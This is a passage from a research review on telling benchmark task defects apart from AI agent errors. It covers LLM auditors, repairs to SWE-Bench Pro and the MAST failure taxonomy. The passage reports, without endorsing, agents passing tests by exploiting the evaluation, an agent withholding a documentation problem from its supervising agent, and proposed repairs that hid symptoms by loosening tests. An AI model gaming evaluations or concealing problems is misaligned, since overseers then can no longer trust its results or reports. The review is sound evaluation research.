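The audit uses three agents. An evidence agent collects the task files, earlier trajectories and public complaints without judging them. An auditor chooses among four labels: no defect, a mismatch between the brief and the tests, an environment issue, or *task drift*, where something the task depends on has changed since release. A verifier agent then challenges the label, looks for missing evidence, runs the reference solution, and checks that the proposed repair addresses the cause. The group added the verifier because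 the auditor did not detect drift reliably in a pilot.

Running the reference solution provides evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. If this known correct solution no longer passes, something in the task has broken. The check rarely exposes an unfair test, because the reference solution usually passes unfair tests too.

Two auditors, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, agreed on the main labels across the 89 tasks with a kappa of 0.80. Buchanan and colleagues note that this measures "consistency rather than correctness". Cheaper models agreed moderately well on which tasks to flag, with kappas of 0.55 to 0.77, but less well on task drift, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.41.

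The maintainers eventually repaired 28 tasks. Against that list, the workflow had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, which is consistent with it flagging 35 tasks, 20 of which were repaired. These figures are retrospective, because the workflow had helped choose the tasks. That should have inflated the recall, but the workflow still missed about eight repaired tasks.

Buchanan and colleagues also tried the workflow on 34 randomly chosen tasks from an early version of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. Human reviewers examined all 34 tasks, flagged or not. They confirmed 12 of the workflow's 14 flags, a precision of 86%. They also found three defects it had missed: a wrong answer in the key, a grader whose results varied between runs, and a question with two plausible answers. If these were in three different unflagged tasks and there were no others, the workflow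 caught 12 of 15 defective tasks, a recall of 80%.

The agents in this workflow may attempt a repair up to five times, but they can only propose the result, and maintainers make the final decisions. Their review matters because some suggested repairs to Terminal-Bench merely hid the symptom, for example by loosening the pattern that a test checked for.

### Whether the auditor excuses the agent

An auditor that reads failed runs may attribute the agent's errors to the task. It is instructed to look for faults in the task, and almost any brief contains a phrase that could be clearer. If it flags tasks because agents fail them, removing the flagged tasks will raise scores even when those tasks are sound. After Wang and colleagues removed every task with a major finding from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent's score rose from 79.2% to 84.1%. Removing those with minor findings as well raised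 it to 90.8%.

In an appendix, they checked whether trajectory mode reports more major issues only because it shows the auditor which runs failed. They grouped the tasks in each benchmark by whether the agent passed and whether the auditor reported a major issue. If the auditor were reporting extra issues only to explain known failures, those issues should appear almost entirely in tasks the agent failed. But on most of the benchmarks, the share of tasks that the agent passed and the auditor flagged was about as large in trajectory mode as in static mode, or larger.

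This is good evidence that the auditor does more than relabel failures, but it can't rule out a milder bias, in which the auditor finds real defects in passed tasks but also reports false ones in failed tasks. An unbiased auditor would also flag failed tasks more often, since defects cause failures, so the counts alone can't show whether the auditor is biased. A stronger test would give the auditor the same trajectories without the grades, or failed runs on tasks already known to be sound. For now, the more direct evidence is the human review, which upheld 23 of 25 findings from trajectory mode.

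BenchGuard's prompt guards against the same bias by telling the model to treat an agent's program as one interpretation of the task, which may be wrong. On ScienceAgentBench, adding these programs helped four of the five models find more of the known defects, and a larger share of every model's findings matched the known list. But this comparison covers only tasks with confirmed defects, so it leaves out sound tasks, where wrongly excusing an agent's failure would do the most harm.

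Giving models more evidence from a run doesn't always help. On BIXBench, the models received only short summaries of runs. With these summaries, Gemini 3.0 Flash's exact recall rose from 45.8% to 66.7%, while Opus 4.6's fell from 54.2% to 33.3%.

### Blind spots that models share

A language model may also overlook a defect for the same reason that the agent did, but unlike the agent, it can see the tests. If both read "sorted" as "sorted by surname", a test for newest-first order will still alert the auditor to the mismatch. The danger is greater when both misread a clear brief, because the auditor may then report a fair test as defective. It is also greater when the answer key contains an error that both models also make.

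BenchGuard's results show roughly how much models' misses overlap. On BIXBench, the five models individually failed to match between 11 and 16 of the 24 issues exactly. If their misses were independent, all five would miss about 5% of issues (the product of their individual miss rates), or roughly one in 24. They all missed four, including an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio" that none of them identified even partly. The models do catch issues that others miss, but some issues are hard for all of them, so a sixth model would probably add less than its own recall suggests.

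Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a task become attached to their solution and forget which of its choices they never explained. A model that did not write the task can notice those choices, as all five models did with the dropped samples. Language models may therefore be most useful for finding contradictions between files, and less dependable when recognising a defect requires specialist knowledge.

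Auditors can reduce their reliance on a model's judgment by running code. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for building graders, describes an auditor that writes candidate answers and runs them through a benchmark's existing grader. A second agent, the refuter, tries to disprove each reported defect, given only the claim and the source code. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the auditor produced 723 findings. Running candidate answers confirmed that the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. When the auditor made a mistake, it had usually exaggerated the severity of a real defect.

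Disagreements between models from different companies can show human reviewers which cases to check. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately labelled 150 trajectories, distinguishing real agent failures from grading errors and broken tasks. They disagreed on 74, and human reviewers examined all of these. The reviewers also checked 30 of the 76 cases in which the models agreed, since both models can make the same mistake.

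## Repairing the brief or the test and running the task again

If an auditor blames a failure on a sentence missing from the brief, an investigator can add the sentence and run the task again. This makes attribution an experiment in which the investigator changes one component, leaves the others alone, and sees whether the failure goes away.

### The outcome as a function

Let b be the brief, t the tests, e the environment and a the agent. The outcome Y of a run is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

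Y = f(b, t, e, a, r)

Here r stands for chance, meaning whatever differs between two runs with the same four components. Averaging over r gives the pass rate p(b, t, e, a). The effect of a repaired brief b′ is the change in that rate with everything else fixed:

p(b′, t, e, a) − p(b, t, e, a)

Because the agent can't see the hidden tests, a run has two separate stages. The agent first produces some work, w, and the grader then turns it into a grade:

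w = g(b, e, a, r)

Y = h(w, t, e)

The tests are used only in the second stage, so an investigator who suspects them can keep the agent's patch and grade it again with repaired tests. If the tests give stable results and the grade changes, the old tests caused that failure. A suspected brief is harder to check because a new brief leads to a new patch, and part of the difference between the patches is due to chance. Running the agent repeatedly shows how often it fails with each brief, but doesn't directly show why an earlier run failed.

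The experiment also can't always show whether the brief or the tests were wrong. When the two don't match, as with the unstated newest-first order, repairing either one removes the failure.

Some experiments replace a single step in a run, but a repair to the brief or the tests changes a whole component.

### Two briefs and two agents

Suppose a weaker and a stronger agent attempt three versions of the customer export. Each agent tries each version 20 times with the original brief and 20 times with a repaired one. These are the (invented) numbers of passes:

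| Task | Weaker agent, original brief | Weaker agent, repaired brief | Stronger agent, original brief | Stronger agent, repaired brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated sort order | 0 | 16 | 1 | 19 |
| Names that contain commas | 3 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Unstated sort order and a huge database | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

In the first task, both agents succeed once the brief is repaired, so the failure came from the brief. In the second, the original brief was adequate and the weaker agent mishandles the commas. Adding more wording to the brief barely helps, but switching to the stronger agent does, so this failure is an execution error.

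In the third task, the weaker agent's script runs out of memory, whatever order it uses. The stronger agent processes the data in batches, but the original brief doesn't specify which order the tests require. The task succeeds only when the brief is repaired and the stronger agent runs it. An investigator who had only the weaker agent would see 40 failures in 40 runs and might wrongly conclude that the brief was not at fault. The weaker agent's failures with the original brief are overdetermined because either fault alone is enough to cause them, so fixing only one doesn't reveal it as a cause.

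Statisticians call this an *interaction*. Leaving out the tests and the environment, which stay the same, and writing a′ for the stronger agent, it is the difference between what the repair does for each agent:

[p(b′, a′) − p(b, a′)] − [p(b′, a) − p(b, a)]

The interaction is 0.10 in the first task, −0.05 in the second and 0.85 in the third. The −0.05 comes from a single run, so it is probably noise.

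Replacing the agent is a less controlled change than repairing a sentence in the brief, because two models differ in many ways. If a stronger agent succeeds with the original brief, the brief was sufficient for at least one agent, but the result doesn't identify the weaker agent's mistake.

### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI had judged about 30% of the original tasks broken. Dan and colleagues first fixed 40 container images and ran an automated audit, which flagged 387 tasks. Engineers revised these until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed the audit. Two more audits followed, to find remaining defects.

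In the *artifact audit*, a language model compared each brief with the tests and the reference solution without running anything. A human auditor reviewed its findings, which covered 161 tasks.

The *failure audit* started from agents' runs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each attempted every task twice, once in their developer's own scaffold and once in a minimal one called mini-swe-agent. For each failure, a model judge read the trajectory, the patch, the grader's log and the tests, then attributed the failure to the model or the task. The audit flagged a task if its tests had rejected a patch that fit a reasonable reading of the brief. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the artifact audit had missed, which brought the total across both audits to 200.

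Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task, deciding which complaints were justified. They had to cite the relevant file and line. They rejected the complaints about 45 tasks, and for 26 of those tasks the complaint was that the brief gave away part of the solution.

The engineers required each brief to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution achieves it. They did not change tests to match a brief, because a weaker test would change what the benchmark measures. If only a change to the tests could fix a task, they usually discarded the task.

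The team also tested each new brief in a blind trial. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new brief alone, and the team accepted the brief only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The trial used a real engineer, whereas OpenAI's annotators had to imagine a competent one. One success proves that at least one reasonable solution passes the tests, but other reasonable solutions might still fail.

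Dan and colleagues contrast this with SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a concurrent repair whose makers checked their changes by having models try the repaired tasks. Model trials are probably cheaper, but an editor who revises a brief until a model passes may stop after a lucky run or write a brief that dictates the answer.

A final review of the whole benchmark led to edits in 340 more tasks, 223 of them only to grading files. The team repaired 391 tasks in total and discarded 89, so it changed or removed 480 of the 731 (66%):

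| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | 247 |
| Unstated requirement | 119 | 22 | 141 |
| Tests that check too little or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| Brief that gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Contradiction between brief and tests | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | 21 |

Many of the 228 repairs in the first row only narrowed a script so that it ran the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite, and the 15 miscellaneous repairs fixed no defect. The repairs therefore don't show that two thirds of the tasks had given wrong grades. Unstated requirements, contradictions and inadequate tests together account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, slightly below OpenAI's estimate.

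The labels also depend on the repair policy. The engineers did not loosen tests, so some mismatches appear in the table as unstated requirements that another team might have recorded as overly strict tests.

### A missing suffix and an ungradable patch

One of the repaired tasks comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security vulnerabilities. The agent has to make vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test supplies an application stored at /System/Applications/Sample.app, whose name the scanner can't read, and passes only if the answer is "Sample".

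Under the original brief, the agent had to preserve names exactly as returned and trim only whitespace. Two of the setups in the failure audit used the folder's name, as instructed, and reported "Sample.app". This output failed the test because the reference solution removes the ".app" suffix, a step that was not in the brief. No agent passed the task before the repair.

Under the new brief, the agent must use the folder's name without its .app extension and leave unreadable fields empty rather than fill them with error text. All five systems that tried the repaired task passed. The change from no passes to five is strong evidence that the brief had caused the failures. But the repair added both requirements at once, so the result doesn't show whether the one about the suffix would have been enough on its own.

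The other case comes from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The task replaces an old setting with a new one, and every correct solution also has to update a sample configuration file called advanced.yml. The hidden tests include their own changes to that file. The old grader tried to apply those changes on top of the agent's edited copy, and the two sets of edits conflicted. The tests could not be installed, so Claude Opus 5's correct patch failed.

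The repaired grader first restores every file that the hidden tests will change. Given the same patch from Opus 5, it installed the tests and all eight passed. The work, w, was identical before and after the repair, so neither chance nor a different approach by the agent can explain the new grade. The old grader had failed 44 runs by Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, because of this kind of clash, and the new one failed none for that reason. Under the three-class scheme, these failures were environment faults.

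### What the figures 27, 18 and 15 count

Dan and colleagues report 27 repairs to briefs, 18 of them on tasks that every setup had failed before the repair. All frontier systems now solve 15.

The 27 are a small part of the edited briefs, which total 167 if the repairs of each type are added up. Dan and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 27, or whether the 15 tasks that every setup solved after the repair are out of the 18 that every setup had failed or out of all 27. If they are out of the 18, then 83% of those tasks went from failed by all to solved by all. If they are out of the 27, up to nine of the 15 could be tasks that some setup had already solved, so anywhere from six to 15 tasks went from failed by all to solved by all.

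The failures that remain on the repaired benchmark depend mostly on which agent attempts the task. The team put 51 difficult tasks into a separate Hard set. Claude Opus 5 solved 50 of them and Haiku 5.5 solved 27, so a stronger agent could pass most of the tasks that Haiku failed, given the same briefs and tests. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of all 642 remaining tasks. Agents can also pass by exploiting the evaluation, so the team tightened the conditions under which agents run.

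### Taking information out of a brief

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse by removing something from an adequate brief, so they know what is missing without having to diagnose it.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with three versions of the brief: the full issue, a summary alone, and the summary plus a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o wrote the summaries, which described each problem in general terms but left out the details needed to solve it. Every model did best with the full issue and worst with only the summary. Asking questions raised success by up to 74% relative to the summary alone.

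In the full condition, agents received the developers' discussion of the problem as well as the original issue. The simulated user also had this discussion and knew which files needed changing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from help that SWE-bench does not include. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the tasks on which it obtained file locations and 37.9% of the others. The model chose when to ask, so the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution.

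A later study involving two members of the same team removed information more selectively. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) kept the agent fixed and gave it 700 issues rewritten to omit up to three kinds of information, such as error messages or the expected behaviour. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated the importance of each kind of information using *Shapley values*, which average the effect of adding something over every possible order of additions. In the third invented task, for example, the first change does nothing and the second raises the pass rate by 0.85, whichever order they are made in, so the brief and the agent each get a value of 0.425. In the study, information about the error had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). The uncertainty ranges overlapped,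 so the researchers treat the ranking as a trend.

Implementation details, such as which functions to change and how, may help an agent, but a fair brief does not have to contain them.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, varied both the brief and the agent. They wrote seven versions of the brief for each of 48 tasks and tested every combination of five models and four scaffolds three times, for 20,160 runs. One version was complete, and the others left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. The constraints limited what the agent could do, such as which files it could read, and the graders enforced them in every version, even if the brief didn't mention them.

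| Version of the brief | Completed the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

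When the brief left out constraints, agents finished the work as often as they did with a complete brief, but every finished run broke a rule that had been left out. Most agents whose brief was missing the goal never produced the required result, so a grade of "failed" covers two very different problems.

The effect of the brief also depended on the agent. The two GPT models had the highest success rates with complete briefs but ranked fourth and fifth out of five when Huang and colleagues averaged success rates across the six incomplete versions. With those versions, switching from the scaffold OpenClaw to NullClaw raised one DeepSeek model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Estimates of how much a gap in the brief lowers the success rate are therefore specific to the agents tested.

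### Restoring the information through questions

In *Asking What Matters*, the agent could also recover missing information through questions that a separate model wrote before the agent began work. A simulated user answered them from the full issue. On 250 issues, the agent solved 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% with the full issue. GPT-5's questions raised the rate to 35.6%. A small model that the team trained to ask useful, answerable questions raised it to 36.8%, with an average of three questions instead of five.

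Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the 36.8% success rate as recovering 88% of the performance with a full issue. By that measure, an agent that asks no questions already reaches 54%. The share of lost performance that the questions restored is more informative. The rewritten briefs lowered success by 19.2 percentage points, and the questions restored 14.4 of them, or 75%. The same caution applies to the earlier *Ambig-SWE* study, which reports that Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full performance by asking questions.

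These results also give a rough attribution for the whole set. Without questions, the agent failed 77.6% of the issues, but it would still have failed 58.4% with the full text. On balance, the missing information therefore accounts for about a quarter of its failures, though the averages don't show which ones.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to classify individual gaps. They started with tasks on which agents had some success, removed one or two pieces of information, and ran each altered task several times. A gap is *outcome-critical* if every run fails, *divergent* if some runs succeed but the results vary, and *benign* if agents reliably succeed. They also filtered out alterations that create a different but valid task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everyone has followed its brief, even though the list fails the original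 tests.

They then gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user about the missing information. The results for 100 altered tasks from SWE-Bench Pro show how much an agent's success depends on using the tool. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs passed.

| Model | Original tasks | Information removed | Information removed, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
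| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

All four models performed worse without the information. GPT-5.2 usually asked for it and recovered the lost performance, but the others rarely or never did. When an agent can ask, a failure caused by a gap in the brief may also be due to the agent's decision to guess rather than ask.

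Huang and colleagues did not answer the questions that agents asked in AM-Bench, but they estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete brief. On this estimate, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints are missing. Agents seldom ask about a rule when they have no sign that it exists. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one answer would restore everything missing from the brief.

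### How chance can look like a successful repair

Some failed tasks will pass on a second attempt without any repair. If an agent solves a task half the time, a task it has just failed has a 50% chance of passing next time. An investigator who repairs only failed tasks and runs each once more would credit the repair with all of those passes. To correct for this, the investigator can rerun the original version as many times as the repaired one.

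AM-Bench shows how often identical runs give different results. Across the incomplete briefs, agents using the Codex scaffold succeeded at least once in three runs in 36.1% of cases, but all three times in only 9.7%. The same agent therefore both passed and failed the same version of a task in more than a quarter of cases.

In an experiment with three models and three scaffolds, Dan and colleagues attributed 32% of the variance in pass or fail to the task, about 3% to the model, the scaffold and their pairing combined, and the remaining 65% to variation between runs. But only one attempt counted for each combination of task, model and scaffold, so the 65% also includes lasting differences, such as a task that one model always fails and another always solves. Chance therefore accounts for at most 65% of the variance, and possibly much less. The task's share doesn't measure defects, because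 the team had already repaired the tasks, and much of that share presumably reflects difficulty. The model's share might be larger with much weaker models included, since these three solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks.

A few repeated runs can help a lot if the repair has a large effect. Suppose an agent fails three times with the original brief and passes three times with the repaired one. If the repair had no effect, the three passes could fall among the six runs in 20 equally likely ways, and only one puts all three after the repair, so the chance of this result is 5%. That is reasonable evidence about one task, but a team that tests a hundred useless repairs should expect some to produce the same result by luck.

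Chance also affects how *LHAW* classifies gaps. An agent with a 30% chance of success on an altered task will fail all three runs about 34% of the time (0.7³). The gap would then look outcome-critical even though the agent can sometimes work around it.

### Repairs that explain too much

A repaired brief can also help the agent succeed by giving away part of the solution. In one task from the email program tutanota, the original SWE-Bench Pro brief told the agent to change the error handling around a specific call in a specific function. Dan and colleagues replaced this with a description of which error the user of the code should receive in each situation, and left the agent to find where to make the change.

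The blind trials can't detect this problem, because an engineer will have no trouble with a text that dictates the solution. The results of individual tests can help reveal it. If a repair to the customer export states only the sort order, an agent that tends to drop customers should still fail the test for missing customers about as often as before. If it now passes that test too, the new text may be helping with more than the sort order. This check is useless if the original gap stopped every test from running, as the missing function name did in pylint-4551.

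If an agent passes after a repair that reveals nothing improper, that doesn't prove the original brief was unreasonable. Suppose all nine existing customer exports are sorted by customer number and the agent ignores that order. Adding "by customer number" to the brief will probably make it pass. But if most engineers would have followed the convention without being told, the extra words only compensated for a weakness in the agent.

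SWE-Bench Pro V2 may contain similar cases. At least one setup had already solved nine of the 27 tasks before the engineers repaired their briefs. Those agents may have guessed correctly or inferred the requirement from the code, as a careful engineer would. To find out, one could give the original briefs to several engineers who had not seen the tests. The blind trials that Dan and colleagues describe used only the repaired text.

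## What the taxonomy of multi-agent failures says about specification

The repair experiments mostly tested one agent working from one brief. Other systems divide a task among several agents that send one another instructions, so a single run contains many briefs, most of them written by language models. Cemri and Pan (2025), with colleagues at UC Berkeley and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in the best-known study of how these systems fail.

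About four in ten failures in MAST fall into a category that an earlier version of the paper called "specification issues". None of the category's five kinds of failure is defined as a faulty instruction, though people often cite the figure as evidence that bad specifications cause that share of failures.

### How the researchers built MAST

The team used *grounded theory*, a social science method for deriving categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. Expert annotators read 150 trajectories, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They described each problem they saw, compared it with earlier ones, and merged or split their descriptions until they found no new kinds of failure in new trajectories.

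An early workshop abstract, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, reports 18 failure modes in four categories, based on four annotators and five systems. The later paper lists 14 modes in three categories.

Three annotators then tested whether they could apply the list consistently. In each round, they labelled five trajectories separately. Agreement in the first round was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. They rewrote the definitions until they agreed about every mode in those five trajectories, then labelled five new trajectories, with a kappa of 0.92. A third round, on another five, gave 0.84. The reported figure of 0.88 is the average of the last two rounds, which covered ten trajectories.

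### What a kappa of 0.88 means

Two annotators who both say "absent" most of the time will agree often, even if they pay no attention to what they are reading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each says "present", then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Five trajectories and 14 modes give 70 decisions about whether a mode is present. Suppose two annotators make them as follows (the numbers are invented):

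| | Annotator B: present | Annotator B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: present | 8 | 1 |
| Annotator A: absent | 1 | 60 |

The two annotators agree on 68 of 70 decisions, so p₀ is 0.971. Each labels nine decisions "present". By chance, both would choose "present" in (9/70)² of cases and "absent" in (61/70)², so pₑ is 0.776. Kappa is therefore (0.971 − 0.776) / (1 − 0.776), or 0.87. If they disagreed on four decisions and each still chose "present" nine times, they would agree on 94% of decisions, but kappa would fall to 0.74.

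A kappa of 0.88 on ten trajectories could thus depend on a handful of decisions. The annotators had also just spent a round agreeing on the definitions, so people working only from the written list might agree less.

More importantly for attribution, the 0.88 measures the annotators' agreement about symptoms rather than causes. Two people can both see that an agent repeated a step but disagree about whether the cause was the model, the software around it or a missing instruction. The score also doesn't show that a failure mode belongs in the category where the team put it.

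Reading more than a thousand trajectories by hand would have taken too long, so Cemri and Pan's team gave the definitions and some examples to OpenAI's o1. Its labels matched the human ones in 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the modes that people had marked, and 83% of its labels were right. The team used o1 to label more than 1,600 trajectories from seven multi-agent frameworks.

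### One category, four names

The second version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* called its first category "specification issues" and attributed 41.77% of failures to it. The third version renamed the category "system design issues" and changed its share to 44.2%. The abstract on the NeurIPS conference's page, which describes a dataset of more than 1,000 trajectories, still uses the older name, so both names remain in use.

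Other researchers have renamed the category again. A prompt in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists its five modes under "Agent Execution Issues". *ASCon* (2026), which presents a model for attributing failures, calls a similar group "Task Execution Errors". Nearly the same failures could therefore appear under specification in one paper and under execution in another.

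Some descriptions of the category don't match its contents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes "system design issues" as improper task routing, inadequate error handling and resource contention, none of which is a MAST failure mode. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the 41.77% figure and describes MAST as focusing on design-time failures such as ambiguous prompts.

Popular accounts go further. Shah (2025), in *Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a guide from a company that sells a tool for writing specifications, describes the 41.77% as "role ambiguity, unclear task definitions, missing constraints". The guide combines this share from the second version of the MAST paper with the trajectory count from the third. Hayes (2026), in *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, gets the 79% by adding the inter-agent category (36.94%) to the specification category (41.77%).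 Hayes then assigns the remaining 21% to infrastructure and models, although in MAST it consists of failures to check the work.

*Maat* (2026), which describes a governance tool for multi-agent systems, leaves out the frequencies of individual failure modes because they differ between revisions of MAST.

### Sorting the 14 modes again

The table gives the shares from the third version. The last column applies the earlier definitions of specification error and execution error to the agent that shows the symptom. As before, the scaffold counts as part of the agent.

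| Category | Failure mode | Share | Where the fault may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | Agent: there was a requirement to disobey |
| | Disobeys the role specification | 1.5% | Agent: somebody had defined its role |
| | Repeats steps | 15.7% | Unclear: the agent, a missing rule about retries, or a tool that keeps failing |
| | Loses conversation history | 2.8% | Agent: the model or scaffold dropped information it had |
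| | Doesn't know when to stop | 12.4% | Possibly the brief, if nobody said what counts as finished |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Agent |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Possibly the brief, since the information was unclear or incomplete |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Unclear: depends on how clear the goal was |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% | Agent |
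| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Agent |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Agent |
| Task verification | Stops too early | 6.2% | Possibly the brief, if nobody said what counts as finished |
| | Omits checks or leaves them incomplete | 8.2% | Unclear: depends on which checks the brief called for |
| | Checks the work incorrectly | 9.1% | Unclear: the checker may have been careless or had no clear standard |

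Failure modes that point to the agent account for about 34% of the total, and modes where a faulty brief is an obvious possible cause account for about 25%. The other 40% could be execution or specification errors, and someone would have to read those runs and their instructions to classify them.

Of the 44.2 percentage points in the "specification" category, 16.1 are failures in which the agent disobeyed an instruction or lost something it had been told, and 15.7 are repeated steps. Only the 12.4 points for not knowing when to stop suggest a gap in the instructions, though in those cases the agent may instead have overlooked a clear stopping rule. Failing to ask for clarification, the only failure mode whose definition mentions unclear or incomplete information, is in a different category.

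This sorting is also inexact, because some agents that appear to disobey an instruction may have reasonably interpreted vague wording. *RoadmapBench*'s label for misunderstood instructions has the same problem.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* adapts MAST to agents that work alone, and its version supports much of the sorting. It keeps disobedience to the task specification as a failure mode. It reclassifies lost history, withheld information and ignored input as failures to carry information from one step to the next, which are ordinary mistakes by the agent because no second agent is involved.

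### Shares of labels, not of failed runs

One run can show several modes, but the 14 percentages add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all the labels. A run with four labels counts four times as much as a run with one. Describing the first category's share as "four in ten failures" would be inaccurate even if every label in that category did describe a bad specification.

A label also doesn't establish that the failure mode caused the run to fail, because Cemri and Pan's annotator found failure modes in successful runs too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares failed and successful runs for newer models. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The association is strong, but an agent that checks its work badly will still succeed if the work is right.

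The same paper presents overall shares as coming from its own trajectories, but they match Cemri and Pan's to the decimal in one failure mode after another. These are almost certainly the original figures, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

### The case for blaming system design

Cemri and Pan make a serious case for the name they chose by comparing multi-agent systems to human organisations, where capable people can still fail together if the structure is poor. For example, if nobody has the authority to end a discussion, a group may keep talking after it has finished the job. Using a better model in each role might not help much with this kind of failure.

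They also argue that a system should be able to work from a short, clear request, so its failure to follow instructions can't simply be the user's fault. One example is ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. When a user asked it for a standard Wordle game with a new five-letter word each day, it wrote a program with a fixed list of words. A more explicit request ruled out a fixed list, but ChatDev still used one and introduced new errors.

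The Wordle case is a small repair experiment. The failure remained after the user's brief became clearer, which is good evidence that the wording of the request wasn't the main problem. The result doesn't show which part of ChatDev was responsible. The agent that wrote the code may have ignored the rule, or another agent may have left it out when passing on the instructions.

"System design" is a better name than "specification issues" because it covers both possibilities. But it identifies a place to intervene, which is not always the cause of the failure. For example, a designer may be able to prevent a model's mistakes by adding a reviewer, but it doesn't follow that the lack of a reviewer caused them.

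### Briefs inside briefs

The designer's choices are hard to classify because agents in a multi-agent system write instructions for each other. Suppose a user asks for the customer export "sorted by surname". A coordinating agent tells a coding agent to "export the customers as a sorted CSV file", and the coding agent sorts them by customer number.

| Party under review | The brief it received | Cause of the failure |
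|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | "sorted" | Specification error |
| Coordinating agent | "sorted by surname" | Execution error |
| Whole system | "sorted by surname" | Execution error |

All three rows describe the same run. The coordinator's message is both part of its own work and the coding agent's brief, so the label depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of "the agent". If the designer's built-in prompt told the coordinator to shorten every instruction to six words, the coordinator also had a bad brief, although the user still received a badly executed export.

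Cemri and Pan describe a run in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent found in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and didn't report the problem. After several exchanges, the supervisor gave up. The example illustrates withheld information, which is the phone agent's fault, but the supervisor's instruction was also wrong, so a single label would leave out one of the two errors.

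Two papers draw this boundary differently. In MAST, mode 2.2 is failing to ask for clarification, which is a fault of the agent that receives an unclear message. In *ASCon*'s labelling prompt, code 2.2 is "Make request ambiguous", which is a fault of the sender. The example is an agent that tells another to "handle the data" without explaining how. Merging the two sets of labels by number would therefore count receivers' faults and senders' faults as the same failure.

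One alternative is to classify the handoff without assigning fault. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes one such scheme, AgentAsk, whose types include missing data and references that change meaning between messages. Another alternative is to allow several labels for each run. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this because several causes may interact.

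What counts as a failure can depend on whom the agents represent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that represent different people or organisations and hold private information. Withholding information is a fault in MAST, where all the agents serve the same user. Between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, the corresponding fault is disclosing private information.

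For a benchmark score, the sensible boundary is the whole system, because the user has no control over what its agents tell one another. The coordinator's vague message is then an execution error, as is any flaw in the designer's prompts. An engineer who wants to repair the system also needs the boundaries inside it. Anyone using a method that names one responsible agent and step must also choose where to draw the boundary.

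### What the interventions changed

To test the case for better design, Cemri and Pan modified two frameworks, AG2, whose agents solve problems through conversation, and ChatDev. They gave each framework clearer prompts and, in a separate test, a new structure.

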